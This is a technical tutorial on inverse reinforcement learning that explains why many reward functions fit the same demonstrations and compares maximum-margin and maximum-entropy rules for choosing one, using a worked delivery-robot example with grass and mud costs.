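# Choosing one reward from the many that fit the data

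## Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action an agent can take in each state, and the higher the agent's total, the better it has done. Biologists have used IRL to study animals. Engineers use it to train robots and other systems, because writing a good reward by hand is hard for most real tasks, while demonstrating the task is often easy. Researchers call whoever supplies the demonstrations the expert, regardless of skill.

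Demonstrations almost never single out one reward, because the observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of rewards. Ng and Russell (2000) called this degeneracy in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A learning system therefore needs a rule for going from that set to one reward or one policy. There are five candidates: maximum margin, maximum entropy, centroid, worst-case value and minimax regret. The choice sometimes matters a great deal and sometimes not at all, and explaining why requires a few definitions.

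### Value as reward times time spent

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual model of sequential choice. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function $\tau$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for every step it lies in the future. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. The value of a policy is the discounted total it can expect to collect:

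$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The same number has a second form, which is more useful here. Count how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted, and write the result as a vector $\eta^\pi$. This is the policy's occupancy measure:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{P}(s_t = s, a_t = a), \qquad J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,\eta^\pi(s,a) = R \cdot \eta^\pi.$$

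Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a policy's value can be calculated in two steps. The first step computes the policy's occupancy measure from the policy and the environment's dynamics, without using the reward. The second takes the inner product of the occupancy measure and the reward, so the value is linear in the reward.

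For example, suppose a delivery robot crosses a yard of road, grass and mud. Its reward is $-1$ for each road cell, $-g$ for each grass cell and $-m$ for each mud cell, so the reward vector is $(-1, -g, -m)$. Trips are short, so we can ignore discounting. A trip over six road cells has visit counts $(6, 0, 0)$ and a value of $-6$. A trip over two grass cells has visit counts $(0, 2, 0)$ and a value of $-2g$.

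The occupancy measures that some policy can achieve form a polytope, a many-sided solid with flat faces. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses this to treat planning as a linear programme, in which the reward is a direction and an optimal policy sits at a point of the solid that lies farthest in that direction. A small change in the direction usually leaves the farthest corner where it was. This is the main reason why behaviour underdetermines reward, because an observer who sees only the corner has to guess which direction led to it.

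### What the expert is assumed to be doing

No inference from behaviour to reward can start without a behavioural model, an assumption that links the expert's reward to the expert's behaviour. The simplest is that the expert acts optimally. Given such a model, the feasible set is the set of all rewards consistent with the data. For an optimal expert with occupancy measure $\eta^E$, it contains every reward under which no achievable alternative does better:

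$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{opt}} = \{R : R \cdot (\eta^E - \eta) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every achievable } \eta\}.$$

These are linear inequalities, one for each alternative, and together they define a cone of rewards. Kim and colleagues loosen them for demonstrators who are known to be imperfect. If an expert falls short of the best by at most $\epsilon$, the condition becomes $R \cdot (\eta - \eta^E) \le \epsilon$, and the set of rewards that fit grows with $\epsilon$.

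People make mistakes, so much of the literature assumes noisy optimality instead. A Boltzmann-rational expert takes every action sometimes and better actions more often,

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big),$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. A close relative, the maximum causal entropy model, has the expert maximise value plus a bonus for randomness. Skalse and Abate motivate it with a traveller who picks a slightly slower direct train over a faster route with several connections. An optimal agent would never miss a connection, but a fallible one does well to avoid plans that fail badly after a small slip.

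For a noisy expert, the feasible set contains the rewards for which the formula reproduces the observed probabilities exactly. This condition gives equations, whereas an optimal expert gives only inequalities, so the set is much thinner, though still infinite. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) write out the feasible sets for all three models and note that each is unbounded, even when the observer knows the expert's policy perfectly.

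Suppose the robot's training data consist of ten demonstrations in a yard where the operator can either cross 2 grass cells or take a detour over 6 road cells. The operator takes the detour in nine of the ten. What the observer can infer about $g$ depends on the behavioural model. An exactly optimal operator would use both routes only if they were equally good, so the single grass crossing would force $g = 3$, which puts far too much weight on one trip. If the operator were Boltzmann with known $\beta$, the observer could calculate an exact value of $g$ from the nine-to-one split. A more cautious observer would conclude only that the detour is at least as good as the crossing, so $6 \le 2g$ and $g \ge 3$, with no upper bound. This cautious interpretation resembles a broad class of models in Skalse and Abate's analysis, in which the expert takes every action with some probability and the optimal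 ones with the highest.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, including the expert's. The zero reward therefore belongs to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{opt}}$ whatever the expert did, and so does any constant reward. Kim and colleagues observe that a linear-programme solver given only the feasibility constraints may return one of these degenerate rewards, depending on its objective or how it breaks ties. Noisy models rule them out, because under these models an expert who is indifferent between all actions would choose uniformly at random, which real experts do not do.

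Behaviour also leaves the scale of the reward undetermined. Multiplying every reward in the yard by ten doesn't change the best route. A noisy expert makes fewer mistakes when the stakes are larger, but those mistakes reveal the scale only if the observer already knows how careful the expert is. This is because the Boltzmann formula contains only the product of $\beta$ and $Q^*$, so doubling the reward and halving $\beta$ leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. The same problem arises with pairwise preferences between responses to a prompt. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) analyses a model that learns both a mean reward and a spread for each response, and proves that shifting the rewards, or scaling means and spreads together, leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Its remedy is to add a different kind of data that ties responses to two fixed thresholds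 on the reward scale.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Pick any function $\Phi$ that gives a number to each state, and change the reward of a move from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The robot now collects a bonus on entering a state with high $\Phi$ and pays it back on leaving. Along any path the additions telescope:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

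Potential-based shaping changes the total reward of every path from the same starting state by the same amount, so it doesn't affect how policies compare. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that such shaping preserves optimal policies and that, without more knowledge of the MDP, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve them. They wanted a safe way to give learning agents hints, and they traced some well-known bugs to hand-made bonuses that lack this form. For IRL, the theorem means that an observer cannot tell from behaviour whether the reward includes a shaping term of this kind.

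Economists met the same obstacle independently in dynamic discrete choice, the study of how people's sequential decisions reflect their preferences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the negative result there to work by Hotz and Miller in 1993 and Rust in 1994, and describes the set of observationally equivalent rewards with a formula that matches the shaping formula up to notation. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that a noisy expert's choice probabilities depend only on differences in value between the actions available in a state, so raising all those values equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this holds however rich the data are. A common fix is a normalisation, such as setting the reward of one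 action to zero in every state. This yields a unique reward, but by convention rather than because the expert's behaviour favours it.

The robot's operator never drove through mud, so the demonstrations leave the reward for mud largely undetermined, as they do for every state an optimal expert avoids. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) works out exactly how much freedom remains. Rewards in unvisited states can vary freely, but the moves leading there may need a compensating penalty so that avoiding those states remains optimal. Noisy experts are better in theory because they occasionally try every action, so an observer with infinite data would see every reachable state, but ten demonstrations may miss many of them.

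An optimal expert's choices also leave strength of preference undetermined, because they give the sign of $R \cdot (\eta^E - \eta)$ but not its size. The operator takes the detour both when $g = 3.1$, where it saves a fifth of a road cell, and when $g = 9$, where it saves twelve. Skalse and colleagues compare two idealised raters who rank pairs of trajectories, one who never errs and one who errs with Boltzmann noise, and find the noisy rater more informative. The flawless rater's rankings give only an order. The noisy rater errs more often when two trajectories are close in value, so the error rate measures the distance between them. However, the result needs the exact form of the noise, and Skalse and colleagues say that many other kinds of noise lack the property. If real operators hesitate for reasons unrelated to value, an algorithm that infers strength of preference from their hesitations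 will get a precise but wrong answer.

### Ambiguity matters only relative to a use

It would be easy to conclude that IRL is hopeless. Skalse and colleagues resist this by asking what the learnt reward is for. Let $f$ be the function that turns a reward into the data the observer sees, such as an expert's policy, and let $h$ be the function that turns a reward into whatever the user wants, such as an optimal policy in some environment. The ambiguity of the data is harmless for that use exactly when

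$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \ \Longrightarrow\ h(R_1) = h(R_2).$$

If two rewards fit the data equally well and lead to the same result when used, it doesn't matter which one the algorithm returns. Skalse and colleagues use the term "ambiguity tolerance" for how much ambiguity in the reward a use allows before its result changes.

For planning in the training environment, the rewards that fit the data are mostly interchangeable. Skalse and Abate show that under the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, all rewards in the feasible set rank policies in the same order, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor don't change. Under the optimality model, the rewards have the same optimal policies, provided the expert takes every optimal action with positive probability and the observer knows this. If the expert settles on one of several equally good actions, even the set of optimal policies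 is undetermined. The extreme case is the zero reward, which fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. An optimal expert's behaviour also reveals almost nothing about how the remaining policies rank. Except in environments with one state and two actions, there are always two rewards that have the same optimal policies but rank the others differently.

That last point explains why a new constraint can cause problems even where the ground has not changed. Suppose the road detour in the training yard closes, and the robot must choose between the grass and a muddy short cut. The demonstrations showed that the detour was best, but not which route was second best, so the best remaining route depends on which of the fitting rewards the robot uses. This would not happen with a noisy expert, unlimited data and the right noise model. The feasible set would then fix the whole ordering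 of policies, and removing some policies does not change the order of the others.

When the dynamics change, noisy experts lose this advantage. Skalse and Abate give an example on a grid where the agent slips. A move to the right lands it on the cell to the right or on either of the two cells diagonally beyond, with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for landing on any of these three cells. Another gives $-1$ for the cell straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal one, so the average is 1 in both cases. For moves to the left, both rewards have the opposite signs. The two rewards are therefore equivalent on the slippery grid, and no behaviour observed there can separate them. If the agent stops slipping and always lands where it aims, it moves right to maximise the first reward but left to maximise the second.

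Potential shaping does similar harm when the discount factor changes. Suppose an agent can go from a start to a goal either directly or through a middle state, and shaping adds 90 to the reward for entering the middle state and subtracts 100 from the reward for leaving it. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the changes cancel, because the later loss is discounted to $0.9 \times 100 = 90$. At $\gamma = 0.8$ the loss is discounted to 80, so shaping alone makes the longer route worth 10 more. Larger shaping terms produce a larger distortion, without limit, so they can outweigh whatever the expert cared about.

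Skalse and Abate generalise both examples into theorems. They measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 that bounds how badly one can do by optimising the wrong reward. If the dynamics or the discount factor differ even slightly between training and deployment, every feasible set under the standard models contains rewards at the maximum distance of 1, or arbitrarily close to it. For the discount factor, the result also requires that the agent's actions have some effect on where it goes.

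How much weight can these theorems bear? They establish that bad rewards exist in the feasible set, and the constructions are contrived, with rewards that would strike any engineer as bizarre. The slippery-grid argument also needs a reward that depends on where a move happens to land. Restricting rewards to states and actions removes that freedom, though it does not remove the problem: the shaping term then contains an average of $\Phi(s')$ under the training dynamics, and under other dynamics it no longer cancels. Nor do the theorems predict that a given algorithm will return a bad reward. Skalse and Abate discuss the case where the true reward is probably simple or sparse and the algorithm favours simple or sparse rewards, and there the prospects can be much better. But this relocates the guarantee. It now comes from the algorithm's preferences among rewards and from their happening to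 match the expert's, which is just what a selection rule is supposed to supply on purpose. (More data can shrink the set as well, particularly if the learner may choose the environments, as Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed.)

All of this assumes that the behavioural model is right. Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error in the assumed discount factor or transition function can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. A feasible set built on the wrong model may not contain the expert's reward at all, in which case no rule for choosing from the set can recover it.

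### Choosing a reward or choosing a policy

A selection rule can pick one reward from the feasible set for a planner to optimise in the new environment. Alternatively, it can pick a policy directly, based on how it performs under all the rewards in the set.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that finding a good policy does not require finding the right reward. Their algorithm may never recover the reward the expert was maximising, but it produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's under that unknown reward. This is enough for imitation. A reward is still useful because a planner can use it to compute a new policy for a new map, where a policy fitted to the old map may be useless. But given the theorems above, any arbitrary choices made in selecting the reward also carry over to the new map.

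Lazzati and Metelli set the two routes side by side. They take an expert observed in one MDP and ask for a policy in another, possibly with a limit on some cost. The yardstick is regret, the value of the best available policy under a reward minus the value of the policy actually used:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, R) = \max_{\pi'} J_R(\pi') - J_R(\pi).$$

If the expert's reward were known, one would make this zero. Since it is not, many methods compute any reward in the feasible set and plan with it. Lazzati and Metelli describe this as optimising for the best case, because the result is right if the chosen reward happens to be the true one. One can instead score each candidate policy against all the rewards in the set, by its worst result or by some average. A policy chosen this way can be a compromise that is optimal under none of the rewards.

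Regret also measures how dangerous a chosen reward is. A policy that fully optimises the chosen reward may have regret under other rewards in the feasible set, and the largest such regret is the exploitability of the choice. Where there is a lowest acceptable value, for example because a battery must not run flat, a policy's safety margin is how far its guaranteed value lies above that minimum. The guarantee may hold in the worst case or only with a stated probability.

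These quantities only make sense on a bounded set. If costs can be arbitrarily large, so can regret, and Lazzati and Metelli show that the worst case becomes infinite for every policy. The demonstrations don't supply bounds, so the modeller has to choose them. A common choice restricts each entry of the reward to the range from $-1$ to 1, but Lazzati and Metelli fairly object that nobody knows what bias this introduces compared with a bounded set of another shape.

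### The delivery robot's problem

For the robot, the bounds come from rough prior knowledge of the terrain. A grass cell costs at most 9 and a mud cell between 0 and 10. Together with the nine detours, this makes the feasible set a rectangle:

$$3 \le g \le 9, \qquad 0 \le m \le 10.$$

The example deliberately leaves out several of the ambiguities. Fixing the cost of a road cell at 1 rules out the zero reward and sets the scale. Making cost depend only on terrain rules out shaping, since the competing paths start and end at the same places. Only the grass and mud costs remain uncertain. The operator's choice shows which path they preferred but not how strongly, so it doesn't settle the grass cost. No one drove through mud, so the range for its cost comes entirely from the prior bounds.

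In the training yard, every reward in the rectangle makes the detour at least as good as the grass, so planning with any of them reproduces what the operator usually did.

The robot is deployed in a different yard, where two crossings, one after the other, give it four possible routes. At the first, it can cross one grass cell or go around by 7 road cells. At the second, it can cross one mud cell or go around by 4 road cells.

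| First crossing | Second crossing | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| grass | mud | $g + m$ |
| grass | road | $g + 4$ |
| road | mud | $7 + m$ |
| road | road | $11$ |

Each crossing adds separately to a route's total reward, so when the reward is known, the robot can choose the best way over each one independently. Grass is the better way over the first if $g$ is below 7, and mud is the better way over the second if $m$ is below 4. Both thresholds fall inside the rectangle, so each of the four routes is the best one under some reward that fits the demonstrations. To choose a route, the robot can either settle on a single pair $(g, m)$ and plan with it, or judge the routes against the whole rectangle.

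## Choosing the reward under which the expert wins by the largest margin

The oldest rule for choosing a single reward is to take the one under which the expert's behaviour beats the alternatives by the largest margin. Ng and Russell proposed it in 2000 to avoid the zero reward, under which the expert does no better than anyone else.

### From optimality to a linear programme

The rule needs a test for whether a given reward makes the expert optimal. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's test for rewards that depend only on the state, so that $R$ is a vector with one entry per state. Name the actions so that the expert always takes $a_1$. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $P_a(i)$ its row for state $i$. The value of following the expert from each state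 satisfies

$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R.$$

The expert is optimal exactly when no single change of action helps. In every state, $a_1$ must lead to next states that are worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action leads to. The reward for the current state is the same whatever the agent does, so it cancels, leaving

$$F_{ai}\, R \ge 0 \ \text{ for every state } i \text{ and action } a \ne a_1, \qquad F_{ai} = \big(P_{a_1}(i) - P_a(i)\big)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}.$$

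The inverse matrix gives the discounted number of future visits to each state. $F_{ai}$ is therefore how many more discounted visits the agent makes to each state if it takes $a_1$ rather than $a$ in state $i$ and follows the expert from then on. Multiplying by $R$ turns this difference in visits into a difference in value.

Many rewards pass this test. To choose among them, Ng and Russell solve

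$$\max_R \ \sum_i \min_{a \ne a_1} F_{ai} R \;-\; \lambda \lVert R \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad F_{ai} R \ge 0, \quad |R(i)| \le R_{\max}.$$

The sum adds up the gap between the expert's action and the next best one over all states. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, and it favours simple rewards that are zero in most states. The bound $R_{\max}$ is needed because doubling $R$ doubles the whole objective, so without a bound there would be no maximum. With helper variables for the minimum and the absolute values, the problem becomes linear and a standard solver can handle it.

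In the robot's training yard the operator has one real choice, at the fork, so the sum has a single term. Crossing the grass costs $2g$ and the detour costs 6, a gap of $2g - 6$. With $\lambda = 1$, and leaving out the fixed cost of road, the programme is

$$\max_{g,\,m} \ (2g - 6) - (g + m), \qquad 3 \le g \le 9, \quad 0 \le m \le 10.$$

Each unit of $g$ adds 2 to the gap and 1 to the penalty, so $g$ rises to its limit of 9. Mud does not appear in the gap, so raising $m$ only adds to the penalty, and $m$ falls to 0. In the new yard, a planner given $(9, 0)$ takes the road at the first crossing, losing 7 units of reward instead of 9. At the second, it drives into the mud, where it expects to lose nothing, rather than lose 4 by going round. If a mud cell really takes away 10, the trip loses 17 in total, while staying on the road throughout would have lost 11.

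The operator supplied neither number. If the engineer had guessed an upper bound of 6 for $g$, the programme would have returned $g = 6$ and the robot would have crossed the grass. A penalty weight above 2 would also have sent the robot across the grass, because the penalty would then outweigh the gain in the gap and $g$ would drop to 3.

In problems of any size, scaling up a reward with a positive score raises that score until some entry reaches $R_{\max}$, so at least one of the expert's inferred preferences ends up as strong as the modeller allows. If $\lambda$ is so large that no reward scores above zero, the programme returns the zero reward, which Ng and Russell set out to avoid.

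The programme sets mud to zero for an equally general reason. An entry moves away from zero only if each unit of movement adds more than $\lambda$ to the summed gaps, and a terrain that appears in neither the expert's route nor the alternatives adds nothing. Terrain that the expert could have crossed but didn't can get a nonzero entry. If the operator's alternatives had included a short cut over three mud cells, the gap to the next best route would be the smaller of $2g - 6$ and $3m - 6$, and the programme would return $g = 9$ and $m = 6$. That is enough to send the robot round the mud in the new yard. So the inferred value of $m$ depends on whether the old yard happened to contain a muddy route that the operator didn't take.

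### Margins as a way of searching for a policy

Abbeel and Ng use the margin for a different purpose. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum $w \cdot \phi(s)$ of $k$ known features, each between 0 and 1, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals of each feature it can expect to collect:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big], \qquad J(\pi) = w \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

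This is the occupancy measure boiled down to $k$ numbers. If a policy's feature expectations lie within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, $\mu_E$, then

$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \le \lVert w \rVert_2 \, \lVert \mu(\pi) - \mu_E \rVert_2 \le \epsilon.$$

The inequality holds for every allowed $w$ at once, so it holds for the true one, whatever that is.

To find such a policy, the algorithm starts from an arbitrary one and repeats two steps. It looks for the weights, with $\lVert w \rVert_2 \le 1$, under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the largest margin $t$. Then it computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when $t$ falls to $\epsilon$, which takes at most on the order of $\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}$ rounds. Either the designer tries out the collected policies and keeps a good one, or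 the agent draws one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities chosen to bring the average feature expectations within $\epsilon$ of the expert's. (Seen another way, this is a game between a policy and an opponent who picks the weights, an idea that leads to worst-case planning.)

A large margin here means that the learner still falls well short of the expert under some reward. By the end, the margin has almost disappeared.

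In the training yard, the robot can easily match the operator's feature counts by taking the detour nine times in ten. Its average trip then covers 5.4 road cells and 0.2 grass cells, as the operator's did, so its average reward is the same as the operator's under every $g$ and $m$. But the new yard has no demonstrations, and so no feature counts to match. The robot needs weights to plan there, and Abbeel and Ng's theory does not guarantee anything about the weights.

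Their driving experiment shows the difference. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous, and the algorithm found a policy that resembled each style. The weights mostly made sense too, but not in the style where the driver stays off the road on the right and swerves back to hit cars. Neither the driver nor the learnt policy left the road on the left, and the weight for doing so was $-0.0001$, against $-0.0487$ for the left lane. Other things being equal, a planner that reused these weights would drive on the left verge rather than in the left lane.

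This algorithm sets $w$ along the line from the nearest mixture of the learner's policies to the expert, so a feature missing from both ends gets zero weight even without a sparsity penalty. Any limit on the overall size of the weights gives zero weight to a feature that affects no margin. The sparsity penalty also gives zero weight to features that have only a small effect.

### The link to support vector machines

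A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates two groups of points with the flat surface that leaves the widest gap between them. Abbeel and Ng point out that their search for weights is the same problem. The expert's feature expectations form one group, those of the learner's policies form the other, and $w$ is perpendicular to the surface.

Komanduru and Honorio picture Ng and Russell's problem in a similar way, plotting each $F_{ai}$ as a point. A reward that makes the expert optimal is then a plane through the origin with all the points on one side. If the origin lies inside the cloud of points, no such plane exists and only the zero reward fits. If it lies on the cloud's edge, some non-zero rewards fit, but under each of them the expert ties with an alternative. The expert can win by a positive margin only if the origin lies outside the cloud, and then infinitely many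 rewards achieve this. The widest-margin plane lies in the middle of the range of such planes, where "middle" depends on how one measures the size of $R$.

One can fix the size of the reward and maximise the gap, or fix the gap at 1 and minimise the size. Both give the same direction. The 1 has no meaning of its own, as *Learning from Failures* (2025), a paper on inverse RL for language models, notes: rescaling the parameters rescales the gap. (Logistic regression, run for long enough on separable data, tends to the same direction as well.)

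Should the expert have to beat every alternative by the same amount? A route that strays from the demonstration by one cell is nearly as good, while one that goes through a building is not. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, make the required margin grow with a loss $L_i(y)$, which measures how far an alternative $y$ departs from the demonstration $y_i$ on map $i$. The simplest loss counts the states on the alternative route that the teacher did not visit. With $f_i(y)$ for the feature totals of a route, they solve

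$$\min_{w,\,\zeta} \ \tfrac12 \lVert w \rVert_2^2 + C \sum_i \zeta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot f_i(y_i) + \zeta_i \ \ge\ w \cdot f_i(y) + L_i(y) \ \text{ for every } y.$$

The slack variables $\zeta_i$ let a demonstration miss its margin at a price set by $C$.

There are too many routes to list, so the algorithm uses a planner to find the strongest rival to the teacher's route. It adds a bonus to the reward for every state the teacher didn't visit, then computes the best route. If that is still the teacher's route, the margin holds. Otherwise, the algorithm shifts the weights towards the features of the teacher's route and away from those of the planner's route.

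| Method | Alternatives | Gap | Limit on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell | one changed action in each state | maximise the sum of the gaps | bound on each entry, plus a sparsity penalty |
| Abbeel and Ng | policies found so far | maximise the smallest gap | 2-norm at most 1 |
| Ratliff and colleagues | every policy | at least the loss, minus slack | smallest 2-norm |
| Komanduru and Honorio | one changed action in each state | at least 1 | smallest 1-norm |

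Maximum margin planning can learn from many maps at once, with different starts and goals, in order to plan on new ones. In one test on satellite images, a single example path that kept to the road produced a planner that followed roads in a separate region, while a single path that kept to the trees produced one that stayed among trees. A classifier trained to predict the next step directly was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its errors added up, so the routes it produced were poor.

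Ratliff and colleagues also suggest ways to avoid giving mud zero cost. The engineer can shrink the weights towards a prior guess instead of zero, or add constraints, such as requiring one terrain to cost at least twice as much as another. If the robot's engineer required mud to cost at least half as much as grass, the linear programme would return $g = 9$ and $m = 4.5$, and the robot would go round the mud. But the safe choice would then come from what the engineer knows about mud, not from the margin.

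### Does a large margin deserve any trust?

One sound argument for large margins is that they protect against errors in estimating the expert's occupancy measure. Suppose the observer's estimate is off by a vector of length at most $\delta$, and under a reward $R$ of length 1 the estimated expert beats some alternative by $t$. The error can change the expert's value by at most $\delta$, so the real expert still beats that alternative if $\delta < t$. Among rewards of length 1, the one with the largest margin over the closest competitor therefore tolerates the largest error.

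Komanduru and Honorio prove a result of this kind for errors in the estimated transitions. If some reward with absolute values summing to 1 gives the expert a margin of at least $\beta$ in every state, their SVM returns a reward under which the expert is truly optimal, as long as no entry of the estimated $F_{ai}$ is off by more than $\beta/2$. The number of samples needed to guarantee this grows as $1/\beta^2$, so halving the margin quadruples it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) reports that the margin had a similarly strong effect on sample size in its experiments.

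The details of the rule matter. On thirty small random MDPs, Komanduru and Honorio's SVM made the expert optimal in almost every trial once it had the prescribed amount of data, while Ng and Russell's programme did far worse. This is probably because the programme maximises the sum of the gaps across states, so it can leave the gap in one state at zero to get a huge gap in another. Where the gap is zero, the slightest error can make another action better than the expert's. The SVM instead requires a positive gap in every state.

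This robustness protects only the conclusion that the expert was optimal in the training environment. At $g = 9$, the robot's detour would remain the best route even if someone had miscounted its length and it were really 17 cells long. But every reward in the rectangle already gave the right answer in the old yard, and the robustness doesn't help determine the penalty for grass in the new one.

Trusting the reward itself requires also assuming that experts' true rewards tend to have large margins. I know of no argument for this assumption in this literature, and everyday choices count against it, since people often decide between options that are almost equally good.

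The operator's one trip across the grass supports the same conclusion, because someone with a penalty of 9 per grass cell would have had little reason to make it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call margin maximisation a heuristic and a rather arbitrary way of choosing. Their example is a driver who speeds either because they enjoy it or because they are late. Both rewards explain the speeding, but they predict different behaviour when the driver has plenty of time, and the size of the margin is no evidence about which is true.

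Ratliff and colleagues do not need the premise, because they make no claim about a true reward. They want to reproduce behaviour on new maps, and they can bound the loss in doing so. Suppose the maps arrive one at a time, the learner plans on each and then sees the correct route, and some fixed weights $w^*$ meet the required margin on all of them. With a suitable setting, the total loss over $n$ maps is at most $\lVert w^* \rVert \sqrt{n(1 + \ln n)}$, so the average loss per map shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Small weights that meet the required margins amount to a large margin, so here a large margin does mean fewer mistakes on new maps. But the guarantee relies on correcting the learner after each map, so it allows some bad routes early on, which may include the robot's first route on a map with mud.

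### Demonstrations that are not the best

Feature matching reproduces an imperfect expert's faults. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) studies many teachers, each of whom acts optimally for a slightly distorted version of one shared reward. A policy that matches their average features does about as well under the shared reward as following a teacher picked at random. Adding teachers does not necessarily close the remaining gap to the optimum, and in the worst case no algorithm can do better. The proof constructs two shared rewards that have different best actions but produce the same mix of behaviour among the teachers, so no algorithm can tell them apart, even with unlimited data.

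Methods that demand a margin have trouble when the expert makes mistakes, because there may be no non-zero reward under which all the demonstrations are optimal, let alone clearly better than the alternatives. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such a reward often doesn't exist, both because people are imperfect and because the model leaves out things they care about. They tested maximum margin planning on the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Its predicted routes matched 75.3 per cent of the distance on held-out trips, only about three points better than assuming that drivers take the fastest route.

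Slack variables are the standard reply. They keep the problem solvable whatever the expert did, but the learnt reward may then lie outside the feasible set, and its position depends on the loss and on the price of slack. The robot's ten trips show how. Under maximum margin planning with the simple loss, each of the nine detours requires $2g - 6 \ge 2$, because the grass route has two cells that the operator did not visit. The one grass crossing requires $6 - 2g \ge 6$, which no positive $g$ can satisfy. The total slack is

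$$9 \max(0,\ 8 - 2g) + 2g,$$

which falls until $g = 4$ and rises after that. With only a weak penalty on size, the method returns $g = 4$ and, since mud still affects no margin, $m = 0$. The linear programme's answer of $g = 9$ kept the robot off the grass in the new yard. With $g = 4$ it crosses the grass, and it still drives into the mud.

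## Choosing the maximum-entropy reward

A margin method needs slack to accommodate the operator's one trip across the grass. Maximum-entropy IRL treats that trip as ordinary data, because its model of the expert allows for some mistakes. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular form of IRL at the time. The maximum-entropy principle chooses a distribution over behaviour rather than a reward. The reward is a by-product that the data determine only in part.

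### From feature counts to reward weights

Ziebart and colleagues start from Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner's average feature counts match the expert's. A distribution $P$ over paths meets this requirement if $\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f_\zeta = \tilde f$, where $f_\zeta$ denotes the feature totals of a path $\zeta$ and $\tilde f$ the expert's averages. Usually many distributions do. If the training yard had a second detour, also six road cells long, matching would give the two detours a combined probability of 0.9 but would not determine how to divide it between them.

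The entropy $-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) \log P(\zeta)$ measures how evenly $P$ spreads its probability. Ziebart and colleagues pick the matching distribution with the highest entropy, since any other would favour some paths for reasons unrelated to the features. In the yard with two detours, each detour would get probability 0.45.

To find this distribution in general, attach a multiplier $\theta_j$ to the constraint on each feature and a multiplier $\nu$ to the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1:

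$$\Lambda = -\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta) + \theta \cdot \Big(\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f_\zeta - \tilde f\Big) + \nu\Big(\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) - 1\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\zeta)$ to zero gives $-\log P(\zeta) - 1 + \theta \cdot f_\zeta + \nu = 0$, and therefore

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_\zeta e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}.$$

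The multipliers act as reward weights, although the original problem did not include a reward. If the reward for each unit of a feature were that feature's multiplier, $\theta \cdot f_\zeta$ would be the path's total reward, and a path with one more unit of total reward would be $e$ times as likely. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) follows the same order, first selecting the policy with the highest entropy and then recovering the reward implicitly from the matching constraint.

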